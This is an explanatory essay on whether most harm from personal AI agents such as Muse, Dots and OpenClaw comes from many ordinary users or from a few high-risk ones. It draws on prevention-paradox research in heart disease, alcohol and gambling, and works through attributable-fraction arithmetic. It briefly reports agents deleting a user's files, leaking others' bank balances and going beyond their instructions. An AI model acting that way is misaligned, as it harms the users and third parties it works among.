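# Population-level harm from many low-risk deployments of personal AI agents

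## Personal AI agents and the question of who causes most of the harm

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one consumer using that person's accounts, files, devices or money. It can answer mail, book a trip, make a purchase or clear out a folder. The best-known examples in late 2026 are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, and OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines.

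Most users of a personal AI agent may go a whole year without a mishap. Across millions of users, even a low rate of mishaps adds up to many deleted files, leaked messages and mistaken purchases. Anyone trying to reduce that total needs to know where it comes from. It might come mainly from a small number of people who use agents dangerously, or from the much larger number who use them roughly as their makers intended. Epidemiologists have dealt with the same problem in heart disease and drinking, and two of their ideas apply here. The prevention paradox is the finding that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without exposure to a given cause.

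### From answering to acting

If a chatbot returns wrong text, a person usually has to act on it before it causes any damage, and some people will notice the error first. An agent acts without giving people that chance. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar or a command that deletes a file.

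Suppose an OpenClaw user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The program sends the model the chat history, its stored notes about the user (such as a home town) and a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, in this case a request to a weather service. The program runs the call, adds the result to the input and sends it all back to the model, which then calls the tool that writes the file. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the program reaches its maximum number of steps. A timer can also start the loop, so the agent may be working when nobody has asked for anything.

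A personal AI agent keeps its access after it finishes a task. OpenClaw can do little useful work without the user's account credentials and local files. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as running on a cloud computer reserved for one person, which also stores the logins for the services that person connects. Users choose which services to connect and whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes each dot as also having its own computer and working across connected apps. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026).

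The tools do much more than search. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. OpenClaw users can add "skills" from marketplaces that offer more than a million of them. Skills are third-party instructions, and some include their own programs. Agents can also remember details from one task and use them in the next. In one of Meta's examples, Muse recalls the dietary restrictions of a person's friends before sending dinner invitations.

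By design, users do not approve every step. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse does not ask again before tasks that the user has already authorized and that Meta regards as lower-risk. Company executives gave the reason in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), saying that people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a similar case, in which a dot finds that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. When the user approves that last step, they are relying on the dot having done the earlier ones correctly.

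### How many people use them

Muse's user numbers are the best documented, but some published figures count downloads and others count accounts. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 10.2 million US downloads by October 21, 2026, six weeks after its September 8 launch, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 30% of US users were still active after seven days. On the same date, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). The most recent figure, from November 18, is more than 10 million downloads, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

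Active use is much lower. Around the start of October, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Later that month, Zuckerberg said about 25% of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, according to Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian account of the same analyst call. That would be roughly 2.5 million people a day if there were 10 million accounts.

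There seems to be no public count of Dots users. OpenAI released Dots in September only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Ortiz that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. On December 2, the company opened Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Early Pro subscribers are probably a poor sample of the people who now have access, so a rate of harm measured among them in October may not hold in December.

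The usual figure for OpenClaw is its 360,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, as of May 2026. A star is a bookmark, and neither starring a project nor installing it requires the other, so the figure is a poor guide to how many copies are running.

The best figure for estimating harm would be the number of agents with live access to something important, but no company has published it. Download counts are too high, since most people who tried Muse soon stopped using it. Counts of weekly users may be too low, because an agent that still has access to a mailbox can do damage after its owner stops using it.

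### What to count as harm

The harms in question are mostly of a familiar, domestic size.

- Lost data or money. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, described on X how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac, an episode that Axios recalled when Muse launched.
- Leaked private information, whether it reaches a stranger, a company or another user. Meta employees have reported Muse messages containing bank balances that were not theirs, according to Reuters.
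- Unwanted messages and purchases, such as a reply that goes to the wrong person or an order nobody meant to place. The sums need not be trivial. More than a quarter of the engaged Muse users who bought through the agent spent over $200 per purchase on average, by Zuckerberg's account.
- Bad decisions. An agent may cancel the wrong insurance policy, or give its user a false summary on which the user then acts.
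- Harm to third parties: the friend whose confidences sit in the user's inbox, the small business that receives a fraudulent refund claim.

Some of these events begin with an attacker and others with the agent's own error. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert who does not trust commercial agents with his own mail or bank details, warned that outsiders may exploit an agent and that an agent may go beyond its instructions. A count of harm should include both kinds of event, but it will miss many of them, especially leaks. People notice when a file is missing, but they may never see any sign that one was leaked.

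Each event is recorded under the user whose agent acted, even if someone else bears the loss. This does not mean the user is to blame. An agent may send a private document to the wrong address even though its user did nothing unusual, and the fault may lie entirely with the product.

### Risk per task, per user and in total

Per-task risk is the probability that one task given to an agent ends in a harmful event. Per-user risk is the expected number of harmful events per user per year. If a user's tasks all carry the same risk, per-user risk equals the per-task risk times the number of tasks in the year. Total harm is the number of harmful events across all users, either unweighted or weighted by severity. A risk ratio is the risk in one group divided by the risk in a comparison group.

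In a hypothetical population of 10 million users, 1% are high-risk, meaning their risk is well above the usual level for whatever reason. The rest are ordinary users, who have common settings and tasks and low individual risk.

| | Ordinary users | High-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 9,900,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks per user per year | 500 | 2,000 |
| Per-task risk | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
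| Per-user risk (events per year) | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Harmful events per year | 99,000 | 20,000 |

In this example, an ordinary user can expect one harmful event every 100 years and a high-risk user one every five years, a risk ratio of 20. Ordinary users still account for 99,000 of the 119,000 events, or 83%, because there are 99 of them for every high-risk user. The two groups would account for the same number of events if the risk ratio were 99.

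The result reverses if high-risk users are five times as common or their mishaps are five times as harmful. If they made up 5% of users instead of 1%, with the same risks per user, they would produce 100,000 events against 95,000 from everyone else. If they stayed at 1% but their typical mishap did five times as much harm as an ordinary user's, their 20,000 events would count as 100,000, slightly more than the 99,000 from everyone else.

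A group's total harm is its number of users times their average risk, so a large group at low risk may cause more harm than a small group at high risk, as the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out about heart disease. Whether this is true of personal agents depends on how many high-risk users there are, how much their risk exceeds that of ordinary users, and how severe their mishaps are. The answer matters for policy because a company can either change the product for every user or target the users and uses it has identified as high-risk. If most of the harm comes from ordinary users, even perfect control of high-risk users would leave most of it in place.

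Total harm also depends on the number of users. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. At one harmful event per user per century, a billion users would have about 10 million a year.

### Four kinds of high-risk user

People are at high risk for quite different reasons, so a remedy that helps one person can be useless or cruel for another.

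A reckless user chooses to raise the risk, for example by switching off approval requests to save time. Warnings may deter this person, and so may making the dangerous settings hard to reach. However, Pirch and colleagues found that running OpenClaw and similar agents securely takes detailed system knowledge and careful configuration. Someone who installs OpenClaw and keeps the default settings has not made a reckless choice, even if the risk turns out to be high.

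Malicious users deliberately use agents to defraud or harass other people, so a warning doesn't stop them. They also have no reason to report the harm, because it falls on third parties, so the company has to detect the misuse itself and close the account.

Some users are vulnerable, meaning they are more exposed to harm through no choice of their own. A person with a failing memory might be unable to tell whether they placed an order, and a person in debt might miss a rent payment because of a mistaken $200 purchase. Lower spending limits would help these users, as would a relative who sees purchases before they go through. Closing their accounts would be the wrong response, especially as they may have the most to gain from an agent that works.

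Heavy users are a difficult case because their tasks may be no riskier than anyone else's, just more numerous. In the table above, a factor of four in the risk ratio comes from the number of tasks, and the remaining factor of five comes from riskier tasks or settings. A person with four times the usual number of tasks and the usual per-task risk would have four times the usual per-user risk, with no dangerous habit to correct. The company could ration that person's use, but it would lose the benefits along with the harm. Otherwise it has to make each task safer, which usually affects all users. Meta's pricing allows for uneven use. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists a free tier, where the company expects most people to stay, and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

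One person can fit several of these categories at once. An estimate that combines the categories could get the high-risk share of total harm exactly right and still give no guidance on what to do about that harm.

### Frequent harms and catastrophes

All of this applies to limited harms that happen often enough for someone to measure a rate. A single catastrophic act, such as a mass-casualty attack that a malicious user plans with an agent's help, needs a different analysis. There would be one case or none, so it makes little sense to ask what share of cases each group produced. If the catastrophe were included in the total, weighted by its severity, it could outweigh all other harms, and the average risk per user would then depend almost entirely on a guess about one very small probability. A company may have excellent reasons to block a use that has not yet caused any recorded harm.

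## The prevention paradox in medicine, alcohol and gambling research

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, worked mainly on heart disease, which doctors usually tried to prevent by finding and treating the people at greatest risk. In a 1981 paper and a lecture published in 1985, Rose argued that this approach could miss most of the people who would fall ill. Other researchers have since tested the idea on drinking and gambling, and their results have depended heavily on how they set up the test.

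### Rose's argument

Rose's clearest example is Down syndrome. The risk that a baby has it rises with the mother's age, and is about 50 times as high for mothers of 45 or over as for mothers under 30. Even so, mothers under 30 have about half of all babies with the condition.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Cases per 1,000 births | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
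| 30–34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

Out of every 100,000 births, about 78,000 are to mothers under 30. Their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome is 0.7 per 1,000, so they have about 55 affected babies. Only about 1,000 births are to mothers of 40 or over, whose average risk is about 14 per 1,000, so they have about 14 affected babies. The younger mothers have more affected babies in total because they have 78 times as many births, which outweighs the older mothers' risk being 20 times as high.

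Rose found a similar pattern in the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, in which about 4% of the middle-aged men studied had a heart attack over five years. The men at highest risk were the 2% who had both the usual risk factors and signs of a poor blood supply to the heart, and 22% of them had a heart attack. Yet this group accounted for only 12% of the attacks, so 88% would still have happened if doctors had protected every man in it. Being in the group was also a poor predictor for each man, since 78% of its members did not have a heart attack in that time.

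"Low risk" in such a study means low compared with other people in the same country. Rose used to joke that he would be very surprised to die suddenly, because his risk factors were so low, but then realized that coronary heart disease was by far the most common cause of death even for men in the lowest-risk group.

This led Rose to separate two questions: why one person gets a disease and another does not, and why a disease is common in one population and rare in another. Blood pressure varied within both groups he compared, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants, perhaps for much the same reasons, but the whole distribution was higher in London. A study of Londoners alone could not have found the cause of that difference if all of them were exposed to it. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only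 inherited susceptibility would distinguish the people who got it.

### Where cases come from and who benefits from prevention

Rose argued that low-risk people may produce most of the cases. He also pointed out that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each participant. He called the claim about benefits the "prevention paradox", but later researchers have mostly used the term for the claim about cases.

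Blood pressure illustrates the claim about benefits. Using data from Framingham, a long-running American heart study, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. Most of the people whose pressure fell would have been fine anyway, at least for many years, so they would have little reason to put up with any inconvenience. Seat belts have the same difficulty, because most people who wear them would have been fine without them. That would be true even if a few reckless drivers caused most crashes, so the claim about benefits does not depend on the claim about cases.

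A small risk can also cancel out a small benefit per person. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose concluded that anyone who wants to give a whole population something new, such as a drug, must produce good evidence that it is safe. He was more willing to presume that a measure was safe if it removed an unnatural exposure, such as tobacco smoke.

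Rose wanted doctors to keep treating high-risk patients. He thought advice to these patients was easier to justify and that they were more likely to follow it. He expected many diseases to need both high-risk and population-wide approaches for a long time.

### When low-risk people produce most of the cases

Low-risk people produce most of the cases only under certain conditions, some of which are arithmetic. The high-risk group has to be small, and its excess risk has to be moderate for its size. In the earlier example, where 1% of users were at high risk, the two groups produced equal numbers of cases at a risk ratio of 99. If 10% of people are at high risk, they produce most of the cases once the ratio exceeds nine, and if 20% are, they do so once it exceeds four.

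Whether the paradox occurs also depends on how risk rises with exposure. If every drink added the same risk, whoever drank it, each group's share of the harm would equal its share of the alcohol. If alcohol were harmless up to some level and very dangerous above it, people who stayed below that level would contribute no cases, however many of them there were. The paradox is most likely where risk rises gradually and there is no safe level.

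The alcohol researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog worked out the condition more formally. According to the summary in *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada* (Sherk, Churchill and colleagues, 2024), heavy drinkers account for most of the harm only if the risk curve bends steeply upward. How steeply it has to bend must depend on how concentrated the drinking is. In the United States, the top 10% of drinkers consume 55–61% of the alcohol, according to figures cited in the same paper, so they would account for more than half of the harm even if risk rose only in proportion to consumption.

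Among Canadian men who drink, the heaviest-drinking 10% consume 45.9% of the alcohol and suffer 44.7% of the deaths it causes, so harm follows consumption closely. Their risk of dying from alcohol is about seven times that of other male drinkers, but it would have to be more than nine times as high for them to account for most of the deaths.

Measures aimed at everyone may work better for some gambling products than others. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, concluded that they may be effective for products whose risk curve is a straight line or "r-shaped", rising fast at low levels of gambling and then flattening out.

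### Alcohol and the choice of dividing line

Kreitman (1986), in *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox*, tested the claim about cases with two population surveys and a study of groups known for heavy drinking. Experts had proposed various "safe limits", and he tried limits on total consumption, how often people drank and the most they drank in a day. People who exceeded the limits were at high risk but made up only a minority of those harmed by alcohol. The results were broadly similar when he changed the definition of harm.

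Kreitman also estimated that keeping everyone within the conventional safe limits would reduce harm by about as much as if the whole population cut its drinking to roughly 70% of the current level. A measure aimed at everyone could therefore, in principle, match a perfectly successful campaign against excess, even if many heavy drinkers remained above the limits.

Critics objected that much of the evidence for the paradox came from self-reported problems. Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä (2007), in *Alcohol and the preventive paradox*, therefore looked at hospital admissions and deaths in Finland, using surveys from 1969, 1976 and 1984 with 6,726 participants. The 90% of men who drank least had 70% of the alcohol-related hospital admissions and 64% of the alcohol-related deaths, according to the summary in Boston University's *Unhealthy Alcohol Use and the Preventive Paradox*. Published summaries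 differ on the figures for women, but in all of them the 90% who drank least had more than half of the admissions and more than half of the deaths.

Research in this area usually compares the top 10% with everyone else, but the 10% cutoff is arbitrary. Sherk and colleagues used surveys, sales data and published estimates of how risk rises with drinking to model the deaths that alcohol causes over a lifetime. The table shows the share of those deaths among drinkers below different cutoffs.

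| Drinkers below the line | Share of men's deaths | Share of women's deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 95% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Lowest 90% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| Lowest 80% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Lowest 50% | 8.7% | 5.2% |

Most deaths occur in the lower-drinking group when the line is at 90%, but about two-thirds occur among the heavier drinkers when it is at 80%. Men between the two lines average about 43 grams of pure alcohol a day, roughly three standard Canadian drinks. The lighter-drinking half of the population accounts for very few deaths, and in the model, alcohol prevents slightly more deaths than it causes among the lightest-drinking fifth of women. Most of the low-risk group's deaths occur among people in the middle and upper-middle of the drinking distribution.

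Estimates that divide drinkers by official guidelines can also differ widely. Sherk and colleagues cite an earlier Canadian estimate that the 12% of people who drank more than the guidelines allowed suffered 62% of alcohol-caused deaths. They also cite *Revising the preventive paradox* (Gmel, Klingemann and colleagues, 2001), which found that people above the guidelines in Switzerland had only 13% of alcohol-related problems. The two estimates use different dividing lines, and the Canadian one counts deaths while the Swiss one counts problems.

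Which group accounts for most of the harm can depend on how harm is measured, even when the cutoff between groups stays the same. The lower-drinking 90% of Canadian men had 55.3% of the deaths from alcohol but 49.8% of the years of healthy life lost to early death and disability. The second figure is too close to half to be strong evidence, particularly in a model that assumes people drink the same average amount throughout their lives.

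### Risky people and risky occasions

All of these comparisons sort people by how much they drink on average. Someone who drinks little most weeks but has ten glasses at a wedding and is injured in a fall on the way home still counts as a moderate drinker. *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems* (Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues, 1996) argued that such cases explain much of what Kreitman found.

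Stockwell and colleagues reanalysed Kreitman's data and added an Australian survey. The paradox disappeared when they looked at how much people had drunk on the heaviest of their last four drinking days, and also when they looked at the day the harm occurred. They credited Kreitman with showing that alcohol-related harm was not confined to a few dependent drinkers. But they thought the paradox had a commonplace explanation: people whose average intake was moderate sometimes drank heavily and got into trouble when they did.

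A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Ninety moderate drinkers each have five heavy sessions a year, and ten heavy drinkers each have 40. The moderate drinkers have 450 heavy sessions between them and the heavy drinkers have 400. If one heavy session in 100 ends in an injury and nobody is hurt on other days, the moderate drinkers will have slightly more than half of the injuries, all of them after heavy sessions.

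In real populations, people whose average drinking is not heavy can account for most heavy drinking sessions. Sherk and colleagues, drawing on Skog, call this a "second-order paradox". The original paradox may also hold, though less strongly, for heavy sessions and acute harms. The researcher Ingeborg Rossow found this, according to *The effectiveness of brief personalized normative feedback in reducing alcohol-related problems*, the plan for a trial among university students.

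Some later work, such as *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues, 2019), compares three groups: dependent drinkers, low-risk drinkers, and people who are not dependent but sometimes drink heavily. A study with only two groups would have to put the occasional heavy drinkers in one of them, and that choice could decide the result.

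The distinction matters most for sudden harms such as injuries and fights. Liver disease and many cancers develop over years, so it makes more sense to relate them to long-term consumption, as Sherk and colleagues did. Their finding about deaths is therefore compatible with the finding about acute problems. A campaign to reduce injuries might work best by targeting heavy drinking sessions, whoever has them, while a campaign against cancer would have more reason to reduce drinking generally.

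### Gambling and the definition of harm

Gambling researchers have argued mainly about what should count as harm. They usually use a questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index, to classify people as recreational, low-risk, moderate-risk or problem gamblers. In a 2016 study of the Australian state of Victoria, Matthew Browne and colleagues estimated how much gambling reduced people's quality of life. Low-risk gamblers were so numerous that their total loss was greater than that of either moderate-risk or problem gamblers, as Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) report.

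Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, had already challenged that conclusion and the wider evidence. They thought researchers had misclassified some people as low-risk. In a large group, even a few misclassified problem gamblers could add a lot of serious harm. They also objected to scoring each harm as yes or no, which understates how often it happens to people at high risk. Someone who misses one bill and someone who misses a bill every month would each count once. They also argued that some studies confused behaviour with harm, or set the threshold for harm so low that trivial consequences counted.

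Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that the Victorian study had asked experts, gamblers and members of the public to judge how much a person's combined harms reduced their quality of life, rather than simply counting the harms. The judges could answer "none at all". This method gives trivial harms little or no weight. Browne and Rockloff accepted that the framing of the questions, or people's disapproval of gambling, might have inflated the scores for mild harm, but they thought only a very large error would change the main result. They also conceded that nobody had yet weighed the benefits of gambling against the milder harms.

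Their reply exposed a problem with the risk groups. A doctor can measure cholesterol first and count heart attacks later, but the gambling questionnaire asks partly about harms that have already happened. "Low-risk" gamblers are people with fewer symptoms, and some have already been harmed. The number of harms in each group therefore depends partly on how the questionnaire defines the groups. Browne and Rockloff said a proper test of the paradox would take one specific harm at a time and count how many cases came from each group.

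*Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (Browne and Rockloff, 2018) reports a version of that test, based on an online survey of 1,524 people who had gambled within the past six months on something other than lotteries. Browne and Rockloff asked about 72 possible harms and weighted the answers to match the known rate of gambling problems in Victoria. For most of the harms, even job loss, the end of a relationship, domestic violence and the need for emergency welfare, more cases came from the three lower-risk groups combined than from problem gamblers. Some severe and rare harms were exceptions.

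That result counters the suggestion that low-risk gamblers suffer only trivial harms, but other objections remain. The comparison counts moderate-risk gamblers as lower-risk. The survey counted how many people reported each harm, so it could not show how often or how badly they suffered it. Estimates for the rarest harms must also be imprecise, since a harm that affects one gambler in 500 would turn up only about three times among 1,524 people.

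Elsewhere, the number of harms and their severity do lead to different conclusions about which gamblers are most affected. In Massachusetts, gamblers in the three lower-severity groups accounted for 72.9% of the harms reported in two population surveys. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, also found that most harms fell in lower-risk groups. But the better-quality studies it covered most often found the severest harms, such as serious psychological distress, among problem gamblers. The review recommended an overall score that accounts for both the number and severity of harms.

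Researchers still disagree about how much mild harms matter. Delfabbro and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many of the harms low-risk gamblers most often reported seemed to involve time or money they could have used for something else. Almost any hobby takes time or money in this way. However, *The 20-item Gambling Harms Scale (GHS-20)* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) compared people's harm scores with their health utility, a standard measure of health-related quality of life. Health utility fell in a nearly straight line as harm scores rose, and the fall was already detectable at low scores. This makes it hard to dismiss mild harms altogether, although the association cannot prove that gambling caused all of the difference.

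Current evidence suggests that people outside the problem-gambling group suffer most of the harms that researchers count, including many serious ones. It is less clear whether they suffer most of the total harm once severity is included. People also move between risk categories, and ANU's *Harm profiles associated with low risk gambling* (2023) reports limited evidence that they are more likely to move into or out of the low-risk category than to stay in it. A one-time survey cannot track these moves, so some of the harm it attributes to low-risk gamblers may date from when they gambled more heavily.

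### Studying harm from agents

A study of personal AI agents would have the same difficulties. "High-risk users" could mean the riskiest 1% or the riskiest 20%, so researchers should report each group's share of harm at several cutoffs. They should count minor harms, such as a misfiled email, separately from severe ones, such as an emptied bank account, and record the task that went wrong as well as the user who gave it. An ordinary user who once lets an agent clear out ten years of files is like a moderate drinker who gets drunk at a wedding. Restricting high-risk users would not protect this person, but a confirmation request before large deletions might, and it would rarely interrupt them otherwise.

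## Calculating how much harm each group of users accounts for

Suppose a company finds that reckless users account for 29% of the harmful events involving its agent. Persuading all of those users to be careful would cut harm by a little less than 29%, because careful users have mishaps too. Sending a warning that most reckless users ignored would cut harm by much less.

This mistake comes from confusing three figures. A group's share of harm is the percentage of all harmful events that occur among its members. The population attributable fraction is the percentage of all harmful events that would not have occurred if the group's members had been at ordinary risk. The preventable share is the percentage that a particular measure would prevent.

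### The formulas

Let p be the proportion of users who are at high risk, and RR the risk ratio between them and ordinary users. If an ordinary user's risk counts as one unit, a high-risk user's risk is RR units. Averaged over the whole population, high-risk users contribute p × RR units per person and ordinary users contribute 1 − p. The high-risk group's share of all events is therefore:

p × RR / (p × RR + 1 − p)

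At ordinary risk, the same people would have contributed only p units, so their excess is p(RR − 1). The total, p × RR + 1 − p, is the same as 1 + p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the total gives the attributable fraction:

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Morton Levin introduced this measure in 1953 to estimate how much lung cancer was due to smoking. Other researchers have since given it as many as 16 names, according to Benichou's *Biostatistics and epidemiology* (2007).

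Anyone who can estimate the number of cases directly can calculate the attributable fraction from case numbers alone. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, subtract the number of cases expected without the exposure (the suspected cause) from the number observed, then divide by the number observed. They cite Richard Doll's figures for lung cancer deaths in England and Wales. There were 11,189 deaths, and Doll estimated there would have been 1,875 if nobody had smoked, so the attributable fraction for smoking was 83%.

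A group can account for a large share of the harm even if its attributable fraction is zero. If 10% of users are left-handed and handedness has no effect on risk, left-handed users will have about 10% of the harmful events, but none of those events will be attributable to left-handedness. If 20% of users have twice the ordinary risk, they account for 33% of events, but only 17% of events are attributable to their excess risk. The two figures converge as the risk ratio (RR) rises, because the attributable fraction equals the group's share multiplied by (RR − 1)/RR.

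Ordinary users produce most of the events when 1 − p is greater than p × RR. Dividing both sides by p shows that this happens when RR is below the break-even point, (1 − p)/p.

### An invented example with 10 million users

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has 10 million users, of whom 2% are reckless. Ordinary users have one harmful event per 10,000 users a year, and reckless users have 20 times that risk.

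| | Ordinary users | Reckless users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 9,800,000 | 200,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Events per 10,000 users per year | 1 | 20 | 1.38 |
| Events per year | 980 | 400 | 1,380 |
| Events per year if everyone had ordinary risk | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Excess events | 0 | 380 | 380 |

Reckless users account for 400 of the 1,380 events, or 29%, and ordinary users account for the other 71%. If reckless users had the same risk as everyone else, they would still have 20 events, so their extra risk adds 380. The attributable fraction, which is the share of all events due to that extra risk, is therefore 27.5%. The two groups would account for equal numbers of events at a risk ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49, so reckless users would have to be more than twice as risky as they are here to produce most of the events.

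The ordinary rate of one in 10,000 doesn't affect these percentages. If it were 100 times as high, there would be 138,000 events, split the same way. The next table gives the high-risk group's share of events for a range of group sizes and risk ratios.

| Proportion of users at high risk | Risk ratio 5 | Risk ratio 20 | Risk ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 33% |
| 2% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
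| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

If a company knows the risk ratio is 20 but knows only that between 0.5% and 10% of its users are reckless, those users' share of events could be anywhere from 9% to 69%. To narrow that range, the company would need to count its reckless users as carefully as it measured their risk.

### Weighting events by severity

So far, every event has counted the same. If a reckless user's typical event is ten times as severe as an ordinary user's, reckless users' 400 events count as 4,000, against 980 for ordinary users. Reckless users then account for about 80% of the harm.

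When the break-even rule includes severity, the risk ratio multiplied by the severity ratio has to exceed 49 for reckless users to account for most of the harm. With a risk ratio of 20, their events need to be only about two and a half times as severe as everyone else's. This is quite plausible, since someone who lets an agent make large payments without approval can lose more from each error.

A severity ratio of ten is an average, though, and a few disasters can dominate it. The 400 events would count as 4,000 if 399 were ordinary mishaps and one was 3,601 times as bad. In a year without such a disaster, the same users would account for only 29% of the harm. A company could therefore estimate well how often things go wrong and still estimate each group's share of weighted harm very poorly. It would also have to decide how many misfiled emails are as bad as one emptied bank account, and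 the gambling researchers' dispute over mild harms suggests that people will disagree about this.

### What a measure would prevent

People often read the attributable fraction as the share of harm that prevention could remove. Benichou says this reading is valid only if the estimate is unbiased, the exposure causes the harm, and removing the exposure leaves other risk factors unchanged. Mansournia and Altman use smoking to show how the last condition can fail. People who give up smoking may also drink less, so it is hard to say how many heart deaths smoking alone accounts for.

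With agents, the side effects could go in the opposite direction. If a company stopped users from switching off approval requests, some might approve everything by reflex, and others might move to an open-source agent with fewer protections. In either case, some of the 380 excess events would still happen, but those that occurred on another product would not appear in the company's statistics.

Researchers seldom ask what intervention would lower the exposed group's risk to that of everyone else and change nothing else. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) argues that if nobody can name one, it is meaningless to call the fraction preventable. Interventions that remove the same exposure may also have different effects. Better diets and more exercise would make obesity less common, and so would liposuction on a huge scale, but there is no reason to expect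 the same number of deaths in both cases.

In the invented example, closing every reckless user's account would prevent all 400 of their events, if none of them found another agent. Bringing all of them down to ordinary risk would prevent 380. A warning that persuaded a quarter of them to restore their safeguards, and so return to ordinary risk, would prevent 95, or about 7% of all users' events. Epidemiologists call this percentage a generalized impact fraction, which is the share of current cases that a specified, usually partial, change in exposure would be expected to prevent.

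A change to the product for every user could prevent some of the 980 events among ordinary users, as well as events from reckless use. A company could therefore prevent a larger share of events than the attributable fraction for reckless use.

Some causes of high risk cannot be removed. A company might find that 10% of harmful events were attributable to the extra risk of users with failing memories, but it could not restore their memories. It could still make the agent safer for them, but the attributable fraction would not show how well that would work. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* makes the same objection to ranking public health priorities by these fractions, because they leave out the technical, social and ethical obstacles to prevention.

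### Confounding

A risk ratio can also reflect ways the groups differ besides the one under study, which is known as confounding. Suppose the risk ratio of 20 again combines four times as many tasks with five times the risk per task. Only the higher risk per task is related to recklessness. If the reckless users became careful but gave their agents just as many tasks, they would have 80 events a year instead of 400. The company would prevent 320 events, or 23% of the total, rather than the 27.5% it might have expected.

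The correct way to calculate the attributable fraction with the adjusted risk ratio of five is to multiply reckless users' observed share of events, 29%, by (RR − 1)/RR. This gives 29% × 4/5, or 23%. Replacing the risk ratio of 20 in Levin's formula with the adjusted ratio would make the estimate much worse, giving only about 7%. Levin's formula uses the risk ratio to work out how many events each group has as well as how many are excess, and reckless users really do have 20 times as many events per person.

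Epidemiologists make this mistake too. Flegal's *Bias in calculation of attributable fractions using relative risks from non-smokers only* reports that in 1998 Rockhill and colleagues called it "probably the most common error" in calculating attributable fractions, and that researchers have kept making it. In Flegal's invented population of 1,000 people, 162 die, and 150 would have died without the excess risk from being overweight, so the true fraction is 7.4%. Levin's formula with an adjusted relative risk gives 9.1%, because overweight people in the example are less likely to smoke.

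The error can also make the fraction too small, as it does for the reckless users. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people with high blood pressure are also less physically active. Levin's formula gives 18.4% as the share of disease attributable to high blood pressure, but the true share is 20%.

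A company with detailed logs could avoid both formulas. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a method in which an analyst first builds a statistical model of how each person's risk depends on all the known risk factors. The analyst then relabels everyone as unexposed, uses the model to predict the number of cases, and compares the prediction with the number that occurred. For agents, the company would predict how many events would occur if every user had approval requests switched on but kept the same tasks and connected accounts. The answer would still be wrong if the model left out an important difference between the groups.

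Without a causal link, the fraction can be absurd. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* gives the example of heart disease "attributable" to doctor visits. People who see a doctor often are more likely to have heart disease, but avoiding doctors would not protect them. Similarly, users who read their agent's activity log every day might have more recorded harm than other users because they started reading it after something went wrong, or because they notice leaks that others miss.

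### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

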